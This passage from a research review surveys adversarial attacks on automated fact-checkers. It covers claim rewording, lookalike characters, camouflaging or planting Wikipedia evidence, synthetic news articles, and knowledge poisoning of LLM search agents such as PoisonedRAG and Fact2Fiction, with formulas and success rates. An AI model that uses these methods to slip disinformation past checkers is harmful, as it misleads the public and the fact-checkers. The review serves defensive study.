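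During these rounds, the new claim had to score at least 0.85 for semantic similarity to the original, and a model trained to classify logical relations between sentences had to label each version as implying the other. For the final count, Ou and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.7 and required only that the two versions not contradict each other. People then checked the claims that met only the looser standard. Human evaluators also judged whether ordinary readers could follow the new wording.

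Checking the meaning during the search raised the rate of valid successes, which also had to pass the final checks, from 23.1% to 36.6%. The surrogate's verdict flipped slightly less often with the check, on 42.1% of claims compared with 43.3% without it.

The test set contained 1,642 claims, split almost evenly between true and false. The surrogate's accuracy fell from 90.5% on the original claims to 57.4% on the reworded claims. Its original accuracy was high partly because it often found published fact-checks that contained the claim being tested. Part of the fall may therefore come from rewordings that made those fact-checks harder to find.

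Ou and colleagues then submitted the rewordings to three other systems that combine language models with web search. The last column of the table gives the best result from four tricks with spelling and characters.

| Target system | Accuracy, original claims | Accuracy, reworded claims | Attack success rate | Best character trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% | 19.5% | 8.5% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% | 18.8% | 12.1% |
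| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% | 31.4% | 8.9% |

DEFAME, the system Yajima and colleagues tried their risk taxonomy on, lost 25 points. HiSS and LEMMA lost about 15 each. DEFAME and LEMMA ended up barely better than guessing, which would get about half of these claims right.

Rewordings are said to transfer when they are developed on one system and also fool another. Success rates on the three targets were between 51% and 86% of the rate on the surrogate, the system used to develop the rewordings. However, the targets have a lot in common with the surrogate, and the experiment does not show how well the rewordings would transfer to a system with a fixed document collection.

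Successful rewordings also changed the explanations more than failed ones did. On a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap, the explanations before and after a successful attack scored 0.47, compared with 0.62 for a failed attack. The new explanations still had to be relevant to the claim, so a reader who saw only the new one would have little reason to suspect it.

Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) used no surrogate in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*. Their program queried the target directly, at most ten times per claim, and received only a true or false verdict. On political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, it succeeded 40.34% of the time against a system named Verifact, 30.35% against one named ICL and 19.95% against Perplexity's search model. Each claim cost 30 to 50 cents and took 45 to 90 seconds. These success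 rates are close to those in DECEIVE-AFC, which is some evidence that neither result is a fluke. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) describes the same two-agent method, so it should not count as further confirmation.

Verifact ran on GPT-4o mini and ICL on Qwen2-VL, both much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Stronger models may handle awkward wording better, but attackers can also use stronger models to write awkwardly worded claims.

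### Why misspellings matter less than they used to

Mamta and Cocarascu (2025), in *FACTEVAL*, made 16 kinds of small change to FEVER claims. They swapped letters ("Liknedin is based in russia"), replaced letters with digits, inserted lookalike characters, repeated words and added "and true is true" to the end. They gave the altered claims, with the original evidence, to BERT and three language models of seven or eight billion parameters. All four models were vulnerable. According to Liu and colleagues, typos, phonetic spellings and the added tautology did the most damage.

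Such tricks work on a small classifier because it splits text into fragments that it learned in training. A misspelled name breaks into different fragments, which may no longer match the name in the evidence. Retrievers that match words have the same problem. In a search-enabled system, a large language model interprets the claim before writing its own search queries. Given "Liknedin", it can infer that the claim is about LinkedIn and search for the company's headquarters under the correct spelling.

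The experiments fit this explanation. Ou and colleagues tested four of the FACTEVAL changes on three systems, and the changes succeeded only 4.3% to 12.1% of the time. HiSS refused so many claims with digits in place of letters that Ou and colleagues left that result out, and people also struggle to read such text. Bethany and colleagues tried four older methods that alter words or characters. These succeeded at most 3.9% of the time against the three modern systems but up to 26.56% against ClaimBuster, an older system that matches words. Rewriting whole sentences succeeded against ClaimBuster 97.02% of the time, largely because ClaimBuster found no matching evidence and returned "not enough info", which the researchers counted as an error.

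Both comparisons exaggerate the gap. The DECEIVE-AFC rewordings went through up to ten rounds of improvement, while the character changes followed fixed rules. In the other study, the older methods need probabilities that the real targets do not output, so their attacks had to be developed on a small substitute classifier.

Small edits to numbers pose a different problem from misspelled names, because a model can usually guess the intended spelling of a name but has to compare a number with the evidence. *NumPert* (2025) reports that leading language models became much less accurate after controlled edits to the numbers in claims. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) found that these weaknesses persist, although extra training on altered claims reduced them substantially.

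### Did the meaning survive?

*AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of this question. It used GPT-4.1 and the smaller Mistral-7B to reword 400 refuted FEVER claims in five ways. A program then split each claim into a subject, a relation, an object and details such as dates, and checked whether every part of the original falsehood could still be recovered from the new text.

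One claim dated the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010. Mistral's rewrite corrected the year to 2007 and added a rumour about filming in 2005. The verifier no longer answered Refuted, so the usual method would count this as a successful attack, even though the rewrite had removed the false date.

When Mistral was instructed to remove or weaken details, its rewordings changed 78.40% of the verdicts of a Gemma-based verifier, but only one claim out of 375 (0.27%) both changed the verdict and kept the falsehood. Other attacks produced far more valid successes, meaning changed verdicts where the rewording kept the original claim. GPT-4.1's more complex rewordings fooled a BERT verifier on 57.10% of claims, with valid successes on 51.66%. Against the Gemma verifier, the same approach produced valid successes on only 7.47% of claims. Across all the combinations tested, the share of apparent successes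 that were valid ranged from none to all, so no standard discount can correct older results.

The usual safeguard, a minimum similarity between the original claim and its rewording, made little difference in some cases. In one test it reduced the apparent success rate only from 41.07% to 40.27%, although the success rate for valid rewordings was 2.13%. Changing a year has little effect on the similarity of two whole sentences. Cen and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 to repair 40 invalid rewordings to restore the original claim, and only nine still fooled the verifier, so many of the others had probably succeeded because their meaning had changed. Their validity check agreed with human judgement 87.5% of the time. They used fixed evidence, so their exact rates do not apply to systems that search the web.

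These findings cast some doubt on the DECEIVE-AFC figures. A vaguer claim can pass a test that rules out only contradictions, since "opened in the late nineteenth century" does not contradict "opened in 1899". The final similarity threshold of 0.7 is also only slightly stricter than the 0.65 that Cen and colleagues found inadequate. For the borderline claims, the figures depend entirely on the human check. If one in five of the successes against DEFAME had changed the meaning, the success rate would be about 25% instead of 31.4%, which would still be a serious weakness.

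The rewordings by Bethany and colleagues raise a similar question because they often contained hedges such as "might" and "reportedly". "The mayor reportedly resigned" can be true when "the mayor resigned" is false. The team used two similarity measures and a separate check by GPT-4o, and set the similarity thresholds with the help of three human annotators. The annotators' agreement on whether two sentences meant the same thing was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They judged sample pairs, not the rewordings that went on to fool the systems.

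### Is this the most realistic attack?

Ou and colleagues argue that attacks on claims are more practical than attacks on evidence because they require no control over sources. Rewording a claim is the easiest attack to attempt, since anyone who can post a claim can choose its words. But outsiders can also edit Wikipedia and publish web pages, so planting evidence is more practical than they suggest. A planted page can also affect every version of a claim. A rewording protects only the copies that use it, so the checker can still refute the rumour once other people repeat it in their own words.

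The new wording must also persuade people. Bethany and colleagues' successful rewordings were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and raised the reading level from about eighth grade to college. A false rumour in that style may escape a warning label, but it may also attract fewer readers and shares. The human evaluators in DECEIVE-AFC judged whether claims were readable, which is much easier to achieve than persuasiveness.

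In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) tried to combine evasion and persuasion by having a language model rewrite claims with 15 techniques common in propaganda, such as slogans and appeals to popularity. When a small verifier had the correct evidence, a randomly chosen technique led it to accept 7% of false FEVER claims as true. Choosing the most damaging of the 15 versions for each claim raised this to 75.9%, but requires access to the verifier's probabilities.

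Leite and colleagues found that making claims vaguer worked best. Turning "50 days" into "approximately one and a half months", for example, hides the detail that evidence would contradict. Rewordings of this kind got 38% of false FEVER claims accepted, and across two datasets they lowered the recall of a word-matching retriever by 54 points. The researchers measured the effect on software, not on readers, and a vaguer rumour is not obviously more convincing. They also required only that each claim keep its truth value, which is a weaker condition than keeping its meaning.

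Their attacks were more effective at making true claims look false. With the correct evidence available, a randomly chosen technique did this to 39.2% of true claims in FEVER and 44.9% in a related dataset with longer claims. An attacker would find this hard to exploit, because it requires rewording somebody else's statement. The company in the tap water example could post its own overwrought version of the warning and show people the resulting verdict, but it could not change what residents had written. But residents might cause the same error themselves if they wrote about the contamination in slogans and emotional appeals.

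## Attacks that hide or plant evidence

Someone who can edit or publish documents can change the evidence without rewording the claim that people are sharing. Abdelnabi and Fritz worked out the first full threat model for such attacks in 2022. The terms camouflaging and planting come from their paper, which appeared in its final form in 2023.

The false claim "Weekly Idol is hosted by Yoo Jae Suk", about a South Korean television show, illustrates both hiding and planting evidence. One sentence in Wikipedia refutes it: "The show is hosted by comedian Jeong Hyeong don and rapper Defconn." An attacker who camouflages this sentence can expect the verdict to change from Refuted to Not Enough Information. An attacker who plants a sentence naming Yoo Jae Suk as the host hopes to change it to Supported.

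### The threat model

Besides the choice between camouflaging and planting, the threat model covers the attacker's constraints, capabilities and knowledge.

Attackers are constrained by how much of the original text they must keep and by whether they can replace existing sentences or only add text elsewhere. Editors who watch the Weekly Idol page would notice if it described a different show, so an attacker there has to keep most of the context. Few outsiders can replace a sentence on a newspaper's or a government's website, but anyone can publish a new page.

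The attacker needs a retriever to find the sentence about the hosts, a verifier to test altered versions and a language model to write new text. In the main experiments, the attacker has an exact copy of the target's retriever and the same training data, but only a simpler stand-in for the target's verifier.

Abdelnabi and Fritz attacked KGAT, a 2020 system built for FEVER. Its retriever picks five sentences from Wikipedia, and its verifier compares them with the claim and with one another. The attacks covered thousands of FEVER claims and edited or added at most five sentences for each.

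### Hiding the sentence about the hosts

Camouflaging attacks leave a sentence of evidence in place but make it useless to the system. An attacker could delete the sentence instead, but a deletion may look suspicious.

The least visible method replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets or inserts invisible characters. For example, a person can still read that a show "is hosted by" a comedian and a rapper when one letter in the middle of "hosted" is Cyrillic. But that letter acts like a misspelling and splits the word into fragments the system does not recognise, so the system no longer treats the sentence as relevant to a claim about hosting.

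A second method hides the fact from people too. A paraphrasing program writes 20 versions of the sentence, and the attacker keeps the one that the retriever considers least relevant to the claim:

s* = argmin R(s, c)

R(s, c) is the retriever's relevance score for a sentence s and the claim c. For Weekly Idol, the chosen paraphrase was "The show has a comedian and a rapper as hosts." The sentence is true and grammatical, and an editor might take it for a tidier summary, but it no longer identifies the hosts. The method fails if every paraphrase keeps the important fact. When the claim was about which studio released the film *Soul Food*, the chosen paraphrase dropped two producers but kept the studio.

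The attacker can also have a language model write a replacement sentence on a similar topic that leaves the fact out. This does more damage, but the new sentence may not fit the page. For a claim about the musician Damon Albarn's debut album, the model replaced a sentence about his school and his band with an invented story about his childhood.

### Planting a sentence about Yoo Jae Suk

The main planting attack rewrites existing evidence to agree with the claim. One model blanks out the words that matter most to the verdict, here the names of the hosts, and another fills the blanks to fit the claim. No dataset pairs false claims with evidence that supports them, so Abdelnabi and Fritz trained the second model on true claims. It learned to restore the missing words of genuine evidence using the claim as a guide, so when it receives a false claim, it fills the blanks with words that support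 that claim.

For Weekly Idol it produced "The show is hosted by Yoo Jae Suk and Kim Jong Un." The system may accept this, but most human readers would wonder about the second host. A filtered version of the attack generates 60 candidates and keeps the one that the attacker's own verifier most confidently labels Supported:

s* = argmax P(Supported | c, s)

This selects for agreement with the claim, and nothing in the formula rewards plausibility.

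Another planting attack uses GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to write a new sentence from the claim alone. It also works on claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes, for which there is no relevant sentence to rewrite.

The table gives KGAT's accuracy under the main attacks. The camouflaged sentences replaced the originals, and the planted ones were additions.

| Attack | Accuracy on Supported claims | Accuracy on Refuted claims | Share of changed verdicts that became Not Enough Information |
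|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 71.2% | |
| Up to 12 lookalike characters per sentence | 25.9% | 42.6% | 90.1% |
| Paraphrase that omits the key fact | 51.0% | 54.3% | 83.8% |
| New sentence without the key fact | 29.9% | 46.8% | 87.9% |
| Evidence rewritten to fit the claim | | 51.2% | 4.4% |
| The same, with filtering | | 38.4% | 1.8% |
| New supporting sentences, with filtering | | 42.0% | 3.8% |

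KGAT misjudged 28.8% of Refuted claims without an attack, so filtered rewriting added about 33 percentage points to the error rate in its row. Nearly all the verdicts the attack changed became Supported.

A small poisoning budget was enough. With a single rewritten sentence per claim, accuracy on Refuted claims fell to 44%.

### Adding and replacing

Camouflaging failed when the attacker could only add text. With up to five lookalike characters per sentence, accuracy on Supported claims fell to 39.7% if the altered sentences replaced the originals. If the originals stayed in the collection, accuracy was 88.3%, almost the same as with no attack, because the retriever found them instead of the altered copies.

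Planted evidence was almost as effective when the genuine evidence remained. Unfiltered rewriting reduced accuracy on Refuted claims to 49.2% when the rewritten evidence replaced the genuine evidence and to 51.2% when it was added alongside it. In the example, the system could have both the true and the false sentence about the hosts and still accept the false claim.

This difference matters more on the open web than in the experiment. Many FEVER claims depend on one or two sentences, so an attacker can hide all the evidence with a few edits. Hiding a fact that appears on hundreds of websites would mean changing most of them, whereas planting evidence might take only one page that the retriever ranks highly. Added camouflage failed in the experiment, but Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest that a future attack could add irrelevant text that outranks the real evidence and pushes it out of the results.

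### How long edits last on Wikipedia

Abdelnabi and Fritz took both kinds of attack from incidents on Wikipedia. The outcomes suggest that it is easy to replace text there but hard to keep the new text in place.

Camouflaging was modeled on the removal of political scandals from Wikipedia. *Thousands of changes made to Wikipedia from within House of Commons* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2012) found that people using Parliament's network had changed the entries of nearly one in six British MPs. Dozens of the changes looked like attempts to erase allegations from the 2009 expenses scandal. *Wikipedia edits from inside Parliament removing scandals from MPs' pages, investigation finds* (Dearden, 2015) describes similar deletions before the 2015 election. Nobody identified the people responsible, but volunteers traced the edits to Parliament and quickly undid some of them, restoring a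 paragraph about an MP's use of chauffeur-driven cars within four minutes.

The Oxford Internet Institute studied what happened to edits made from Parliament to ten MPs' pages that year. It judged only two of the attempts very successful, and one of those had added neutral facts about an MP's background. Volunteers reversed most of the edits that looked political.

One of the examples behind planting, an edit that called a controversial medical procedure "well documented and studied", was even less successful than the Fact-Saboteurs paper implies. An unidentified user proposed it in January 2013 for Wikipedia's page on kyphoplasty, a back procedure. The Atlantic's *The Covert World of People Trying to Edit Wikipedia—for Pay* (2015) reports that James Heilman, an emergency physician who edits medical articles, rejected the change. *Paid editing; traffic drop; Nicki Minaj* (2015), in The Signpost,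 a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, reports that he then had a dispute with employees of Medtronic, which sells a kit for the procedure. A consultant to the company emailed him, and the correspondence went to more than 300 other people, including one of his former professors. Heilman found this intimidating, and similar pressure may wear down other volunteers who reject an attacker's edits.

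Croatian Wikipedia is the serious case because the people distorting its articles were also in charge of moderation. According to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*, a group of administrators had de facto control of the site from 2011 to 2020 and filled it with historical revisionism. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) credits the recovery largely to other volunteers, whose efforts led to the removal of many of the administrators. It adds that the Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions did not appear to have been captured in the same way, and looks for the reason in how each community governed itself. A fact-checking system that relied only on the Croatian edition would have had nine years of planted evidence and little on the site to contradict it.

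A Wikipedia edit that volunteers revert after four minutes usually won't affect a system that reads the site live. But a system that keeps its own copy of Wikipedia, and happens to update it during those minutes, will keep using the altered text after the revert.

### What the attacker has to know

The main experiments gave the attacker a copy of KGAT's retriever, which a real attacker might not have. Abdelnabi and Fritz repeated some attacks with a retriever they trained separately, and the results barely changed. An older retriever of a different design worked nearly as well. The lookalike attack lowered KGAT's overall accuracy to 47% with this older retriever, compared with 45% with the exact copy.

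Most attacks stayed within about 3.5 points of their original strength when trained on a tenth of the data. The attack that generates new sentences became stronger, because its language model, trained on fewer examples, wrote simpler sentences that supported the claim more directly. More elaborate sentences looked more like real Wikipedia text but were less effective, so an attacker may have to choose between deceiving the software and writing text that a Wikipedia editor would accept.

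Attackers also cannot control how other people will word a rumour. Abdelnabi and Fritz tested whether this matters by planting evidence for one wording of each claim and then checking a paraphrase, such as "Marshall Mathers is Murda Beatz's real name" in place of "Murda Beatz's real name is Marshall Mathers". Accuracy on Refuted claims was 40.5% for the original wordings and 39.1% for the paraphrases, so planted evidence works against other wordings too. The test somewhat favoured the attacker, though, because it included only paraphrases that the system had judged the same way as the originals before the attack.

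Abdelnabi and Fritz's results on three other verifiers give some idea of which attacks would still work if the technology changed. An attack with five lookalike characters cut accuracy on Supported claims to 39.9% on one verifier but only to 65.1% on another, because its effect depends on how a particular model splits up text. A better model can overcome this attack. Replacing the evidence with a sentence that lacks the key fact cut accuracy to between 30% and 34% on all three verifiers, and a better model would not solve this problem because the fact is no longer in the evidence.

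### Why true claims were harder to refute

An attacker who wants a true claim labelled Refuted first needs a statement that contradicts it. Suppose the claim is that Jeong Hyeong-don hosts Weekly Idol. Evidence that Yoo Jae Suk hosts the show does not contradict this, because a show can have several hosts. Evidence that Jeong does not host the show would contradict it, but the language models in these experiments handled negation badly and sometimes produced support for the statement they were supposed to deny.

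Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) had already run into this problem in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*. When they generated counterclaims automatically and planted articles based on them, KGAT's accuracy on Supported claims rose from 86.2% to 87.5%. They then wrote counterclaims for 100 claims by hand, and accuracy rose from 92% to 93%. One of these counterclaims was that the singer Bessie Smith could not sing, but the article the language model wrote for it said she was scheduled to perform at a football game.

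Abdelnabi and Fritz wrote counterclaims for 150 true claims and had a little more success, because accuracy fell as they planted more sentences. In a separate test, they removed the genuine evidence, which cut accuracy from 91.3% to 42.0%. Adding the planted evidence raised it to 52.6%, so some of the planted sentences must have helped the claims they were meant to refute. The rest had some of the intended effect, since the share of changed verdicts that became Not Enough Information fell from 86.4% to 38.4%, and the others became Refuted.

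Bad counterclaims only partly explain why planted evidence can fail to refute a true claim. For the true claim that Fox 2000 Pictures released *Soul Food*, the retriever returned the genuine sentence along with three planted ones that named Columbia Pictures instead. The verifier still labeled the claim Supported, and its confidence fell only from 0.96 to 0.86. Abdelnabi and Fritz suspect that the verifier looks for any sentence that agrees with the claim and ignores those that disagree, because its training data contained no conflicting evidence. That would explain why three planted sentences failed to refute this claim, even though one can be enough to get a false claim accepted.

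If they are right, this resistance to false flags is a side effect of a defect. A verifier that weighed both sides would be harder to fool with a single supporting sentence, but it might also give more weight to planted refutations. The company in the tap water example could not have relied on planted refutations to fool KGAT. It could have hidden the evidence for the residents' warning, but the verdict would probably have been Not Enough Information, which would not have got the residents' posts hidden.

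The propaganda-style rewordings that Leite and colleagues tested had the opposite effect, harming true claims more than false ones. Whether a system is more vulnerable on true or false claims therefore depends on whether the attacker changes the claim or the evidence.

### Synthetic articles

Du and colleagues were interested in news events, where rumours can appear before any reliable account exists. In their main attack, they gave a claim as a headline to Grover, a language model trained to imitate news articles, and had it write ten articles. They split the articles into paragraphs and added them to the Wikipedia text that FEVER systems search. They tested three systems on claims labelled Refuted or Not Enough Information.

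| System | No attack | One planted sentence | Ten planted articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorefBERT | 73.1% | 34.8% | 28.6% |
| KGAT | 70.8% | 34.1% | 29.0% |
| MLA | 75.9% | 60.9% | 51.9% |

Claims that Wikipedia had too little evidence to support or refute were the most vulnerable. KGAT's accuracy fell from 69.0% to 15.6% on these claims and from 72.5% to 42.5% on Refuted claims. When no genuine evidence contradicts a planted article, the verifier has no basis for rejecting it, and this would also be true of many breaking stories.

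Most of the damage came from the content of the planted sentences, not from their taking places that would have gone to real evidence. When Du and colleagues put random Wikipedia sentences in the same places, KGAT lost less than 7 points on Refuted claims, compared with 30 for the planted text.

MLA's resistance came largely from its retriever, which was trained to distinguish useful sentences from irrelevant ones on the same page. Under attack, MLA's accuracy on Refuted claims fell only from 78.7% to 71.8%. With KGAT's weaker retriever, MLA scored 23.4% under attack. The swap itself may explain some of that drop, because a verifier adapts to the kind of evidence its own retriever supplies. Still, keeping planted text away from the verifier seems to have worked better than relying on the verifier to reject it.

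Another attack inserted false sentences into existing articles. Paraphrases of the claim reduced CorefBERT's accuracy to 32.6%. Copying the claim itself into an article reduced it to 4.8%, and KGAT's to 11.9%. The strongest attack in the paper therefore needed no language model. An attentive Wikipedia editor would probably remove the copied claim, but nobody would remove it from a website that the attacker owns.

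Du and colleagues also tested whether ordinary online text does the same damage by giving the systems access to 74 million news documents. KGAT's accuracy fell by less than 4 points. This comparison overstates the difference between machine-written and human disinformation, because few people publish lies about the subjects of FEVER claims. But it shows that text aimed at one claim is far more harmful than a large amount of loosely related text.

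The effect also appeared outside FEVER. On 300 scientific claims, three systems lost between 14 and 25 points on a measure of how well they labelled research abstracts, even though Grover's articles did not read like abstracts. For a system that used Google Search to check claims about COVID-19, the score on false claims fell from 83.8% to 69.4%.

Two features of the FEVER experiment favoured the attacker. Du and colleagues assumed that the retriever would find a planted article if its title mentioned the right names, and Grover copied the claim word for word in about a fifth of cases. Abdelnabi and Fritz avoided such copies. On Refuted claims, their filtered rewriting did slightly better with two planted sentences than Grover did with ten articles.

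### What these experiments leave out

Both studies rely mainly on a dataset with a single source of evidence, Wikipedia, so no other source can contradict what an attacker changes there. Professional fact-checkers compare several sources, so a successful edit to Wikipedia would affect only part of what they read. Abdelnabi and Fritz accept that this reduces the practical effect of their attacks and recommend that systems also consult independent sources. For ethical reasons, they never made the edits on the real Wikipedia, so their view that the subtler ones would escape notice is untested.

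Neither study measured whether the planted evidence would change a person's mind about a claim. Du and colleagues came closest by showing crowdworkers five retrieved sentences for each of 1,000 claims and asking which ones a machine had written. The workers found only 23.6% of the machine-written sentences, and 48.6% of the sentences they flagged were machine-written. But people can fail to recognise machine writing and still not believe it. For example, a reader could think a person wrote the sentence about Kim Jong Un and still consider it a joke.

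The models are also old. GPT-2 and Grover wrote clumsy text by current standards, and the verifiers were small classifiers that had little information beyond their training data. These figures therefore cannot be used to predict how well the attacks would work against current search-based systems that use large language models.

### Missing and misleading evidence in four languages

*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, published in November 2026, partly closes this gap. It tests two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 190 claims in each of English, German, Greek and Romanian. Both are small models from 2024, well behind the best of late 2026 but closer to current systems than KGAT is.

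For each claim, the models received a professional fact-checking article from which another language model had removed any sentence that gave away the verdict. The study then damaged the articles in four ways: deleting random sentences, deleting the sentences most similar to the claim, swapping sentences for unrelated ones, or altering details in the sentences most similar to the claim. Each change affected 40% or 70% of the targeted sentences.

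Altered details did by far the most harm. On English claims, Llama scored 80.0% with intact evidence and 55.8% when 40% of the most relevant sentences were missing. It scored 22.1% when the same share contained misleading edits, and 16.8% at the higher level. Deletion is the crudest form of camouflaging, while the edits resemble an attack that replaces evidence with a false version. The ranking matches the older experiments on Refuted claims, where the best planting attack did more damage than the best camouflaging attack.

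The comparison is limited because the edits were not written to support the claim, and a low score could mean either that the model accepted a false claim or that it left the claim unresolved. The damaged sentences always replaced the originals, so the study did not test whether a language model would reject a planted sentence when it could also see the genuine one.

The dataset had no Supported claims in these languages, and the study counted an answer as correct only if it was Refuted, so a model that always answered Refuted would have scored 100%. This matters little for English, where 181 of the 190 claims were Refuted, but in German only 109 were. Llama's German score of 70.5% is higher than the share of German claims that were Refuted, so it seems to measure how often the model answered Refuted rather than how often it was right.

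The study also had two larger language models grade the explanations. Under the heavier misleading edits, Llama's average grade from one of these models on English claims fell only from 19 to 15.5 out of 25, while its accuracy fell by 63 points. The study concludes that automated grading may underestimate the damage. A simpler explanation is that the graders assessed how well Llama used the evidence it was given, and a model can reason competently from a false document. A fact-checker who judges a verdict by the quality of its justification would get little warning that somebody had changed the evidence.

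Llama was unreliable in Greek and Romanian even when nobody had tampered with the evidence, scoring 24.7% and 17.9%. Translating the claims into English raised these scores to 64.2% and 50.5%. An attacker who wants a false claim in Romanian to escape refutation may not need to attack a system like this. Translation would help with the model's weakness in the language, but it would not correct a local source that someone had already taken over, as happened to Croatian Wikipedia.

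## Poisoning fact-checkers that search the web and reason with language models

Unlike KGAT, a current language model has extensive knowledge from training, can run several searches and can give reasons for discounting a source. These abilities should make planted evidence less effective, and with some models they do. Published attack success rates range from 0% to above 90%, depending on the model, the task and how much help the researchers gave the attacker.

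Most of this research concerns knowledge poisoning, in which an attacker plants passages in the collection that a language-model system retrieves from. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced the attack that later studies use for comparison. The attack targeted simple question-answering systems, which retrieve passages once and ask a language model for a short answer based on them. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) gives the attack's success rate against GPT-4 as 90% to 99% with five planted passages per question.

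A fact-checker is a harder target. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIT*, describe three hurdles. The retriever has to return the planted passage, the passage has to sway the verifier although genuine evidence sits beside it, and the system has to write a justification that fits the false verdict. The chance of complete success is a product:

success = P(retrieved) × P(verdict flips, if retrieved) × P(justification fits, if the verdict flips)

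With made-up values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, the attack succeeds on about 49% of claims. If the attacker needs only the label, for instance to get past an automatic flagger that displays no explanation, the last term drops out and the attack succeeds on 54%.

### Getting into the evidence

Modern retrievers usually convert the claim and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then return the passages whose numbers are closest to the claim's. PoisonedRAG exploits this by copying the target question into each planted passage, before the text supporting the false answer.

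The trick is less reliable when a system has a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the results. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, tested this on 500 questions with a small Llama model. An ordinary reranker, trained only on harmless documents, cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 72.6% to 34.8%. The success rate of an attack that used a single templated document fell from 85.8% to 3.0%. Yang and colleagues then wrote more coherent passages and report that these still worked against a reranker, so rerankers protect mainly against less coherent passages.

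The size of the collection matters too. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 61% to 91% with one planted document per question, but its main collections held only 115 to 9,139 genuine passages. *FORGE* (2026) notes that on the open web, a planted document has to outrank real pages before an agent will read it.

An attacker can avoid that competition by adding text to a page that already ranks well. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) ran 176 questions through three research agents, systems that search the web repeatedly and write a report, and noted which Reddit threads and other user-written pages recurred. They then simulated an edit to the most frequent page by adding about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to its search snippet, but only when a real search returned that page. One agent received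 the altered snippet in 60.6% of runs and mentioned the invention in 50.6% of those, for an overall rate of 30.7%. On questions about supplements, user-written pages rarely recurred and the agents almost never received the altered snippet.

The goal there was promotion rather than a false verdict, and the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a weak model by late 2026. But most other experiments avoid much of this difficulty by putting the planted text straight into the collection or search results.

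### Competing with genuine evidence

Qazi and colleagues point out that a passage of gibberish can rank first and still have no effect if the verifier ignores it. In one of their examples, a language model wrote five sentences against the true claim that Amazon asked the public for donations to fund sick leave for contractors and seasonal workers. One sentence cites an invented company statement denying the appeal. Another describes some support from Amazon but limits it to full-time corporate staff, which lets a verifier accept part of the genuine evidence and still reject the claim.

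Qazi and colleagues planted such sentences only in the verifier's training evidence and let it search a clean collection during the test. On a dataset with six grades of truth, the planted sentences made up 7.4% of the training collection but as much as 35.2% of what the retriever returned from it. The verifier's F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken labels, fell from 0.28 to 0.15 in the worst case. On a dataset with three labels, it fell by 1% to 15%. Poisoned training evidence can therefore make a verifier less accurate, but these figures don't measure what happens when a working system retrieves a forgery.

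A false justification can make a forgery more convincing. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) uses the term "citation laundering" for reports that cite a poisoned source and so lend it credibility. A reader who follows the link will find a page that supports the report's statement.

### Why sub-questions get in the way

InFact, the winner of the 2024 AVeriTeC contest, writes questions about a claim, looks for evidence on each and combines the answers. DEFAME plans each search based on what it has already found.

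He and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a false claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. A PoisonedRAG attack would plant statements that Connery's friends confirm the letter. Those statements don't answer the question of where the story first appeared, and a search on that question leads to Scoopertino, a satirical site about Apple. That answer alone is enough to show that the claim is false, even if planted passages have corrupted the answers to other questions.

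To measure the effect, He and colleagues ran PoisonedRAG against InFact, DEFAME and a simple system that searches once for the whole claim. With 8 planted passages for every 100 genuine ones, the attack reversed 57.4% of the simple system's correct verdicts, 45.3% of InFact's and 42.4% of DEFAME's.

The reason seems to differ between InFact and DEFAME. Planted passages made up 88.1% of the simple system's retrieved evidence but 63.2% of InFact's, so many of them no longer matched the searches. They still made up 83.9% of DEFAME's evidence, but its model apparently processed them and often treated them as inconclusive on the point being checked.

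### Fact2Fiction

Fact2Fiction, an attack designed by He and colleagues, copies how these systems break up a claim. The attacker has black-box access and can add passages to the collection. Before adding any, the attacker submits the claim and reads the verdict and justification, which bots such as Grok on X give to anyone who asks.

Suppose the claim is that New Zealand's new Food Bill bans gardening. The system refutes it and explains that the bill places minor limits on community gardening but protects people's right to grow and trade their own food. The explanation shows the attacker which point to contest, so Fact2Fiction plans a passage about strict registration rules for sharing and trading food, which supposedly limit private gardening as well. A passage saying only that the bill restricts gardening would not rebut the explanation.

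A language model does the planning. It breaks the claim into as many as ten questions and settles on a false answer to each, so that the planted passages don't contradict one another. It then rates how much each answer matters to the justification and divides the passages accordingly:

m_k ≈ m × w_k / (w_1 + … + w_n)

m is the number of passages the attacker can plant, w_k is the weight of question k, and m_k is the number of passages assigned to that question. With eight passages and question weights of 6, 3 and 1, the questions get about five, two and one passages. Finally, the model predicts which searches the system will run for each question and puts one at the start of each passage.

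The test used AVeriTeC claims that each system had correctly labelled Supported or Refuted, and an attack succeeded only if it reversed the verdict. Both the attack and the fact-checkers used GPT-4o mini. Each claim had its own collection of genuine passages, averaging 823, so a poisoning budget of 1% meant roughly eight planted passages. Each planted passage was at most 30 words long.

| System | Poisoning budget | PoisonedRAG | Fact2Fiction | Difference in points |
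|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple system | 1% | 42.4% | 43.4% | 1.0 |
| Simple system | 8% | 57.4% | 65.7% | 8.3 |
| DEFAME | 1% | 33.5% | 42.4% | 8.9 |
| DEFAME | 8% | 42.4% | 63.6% | 21.2 |
| InFact | 1% | 35.8% | 46.0% | 10.2 |
| InFact | 8% | 45.3% | 59.9% | 14.6 |

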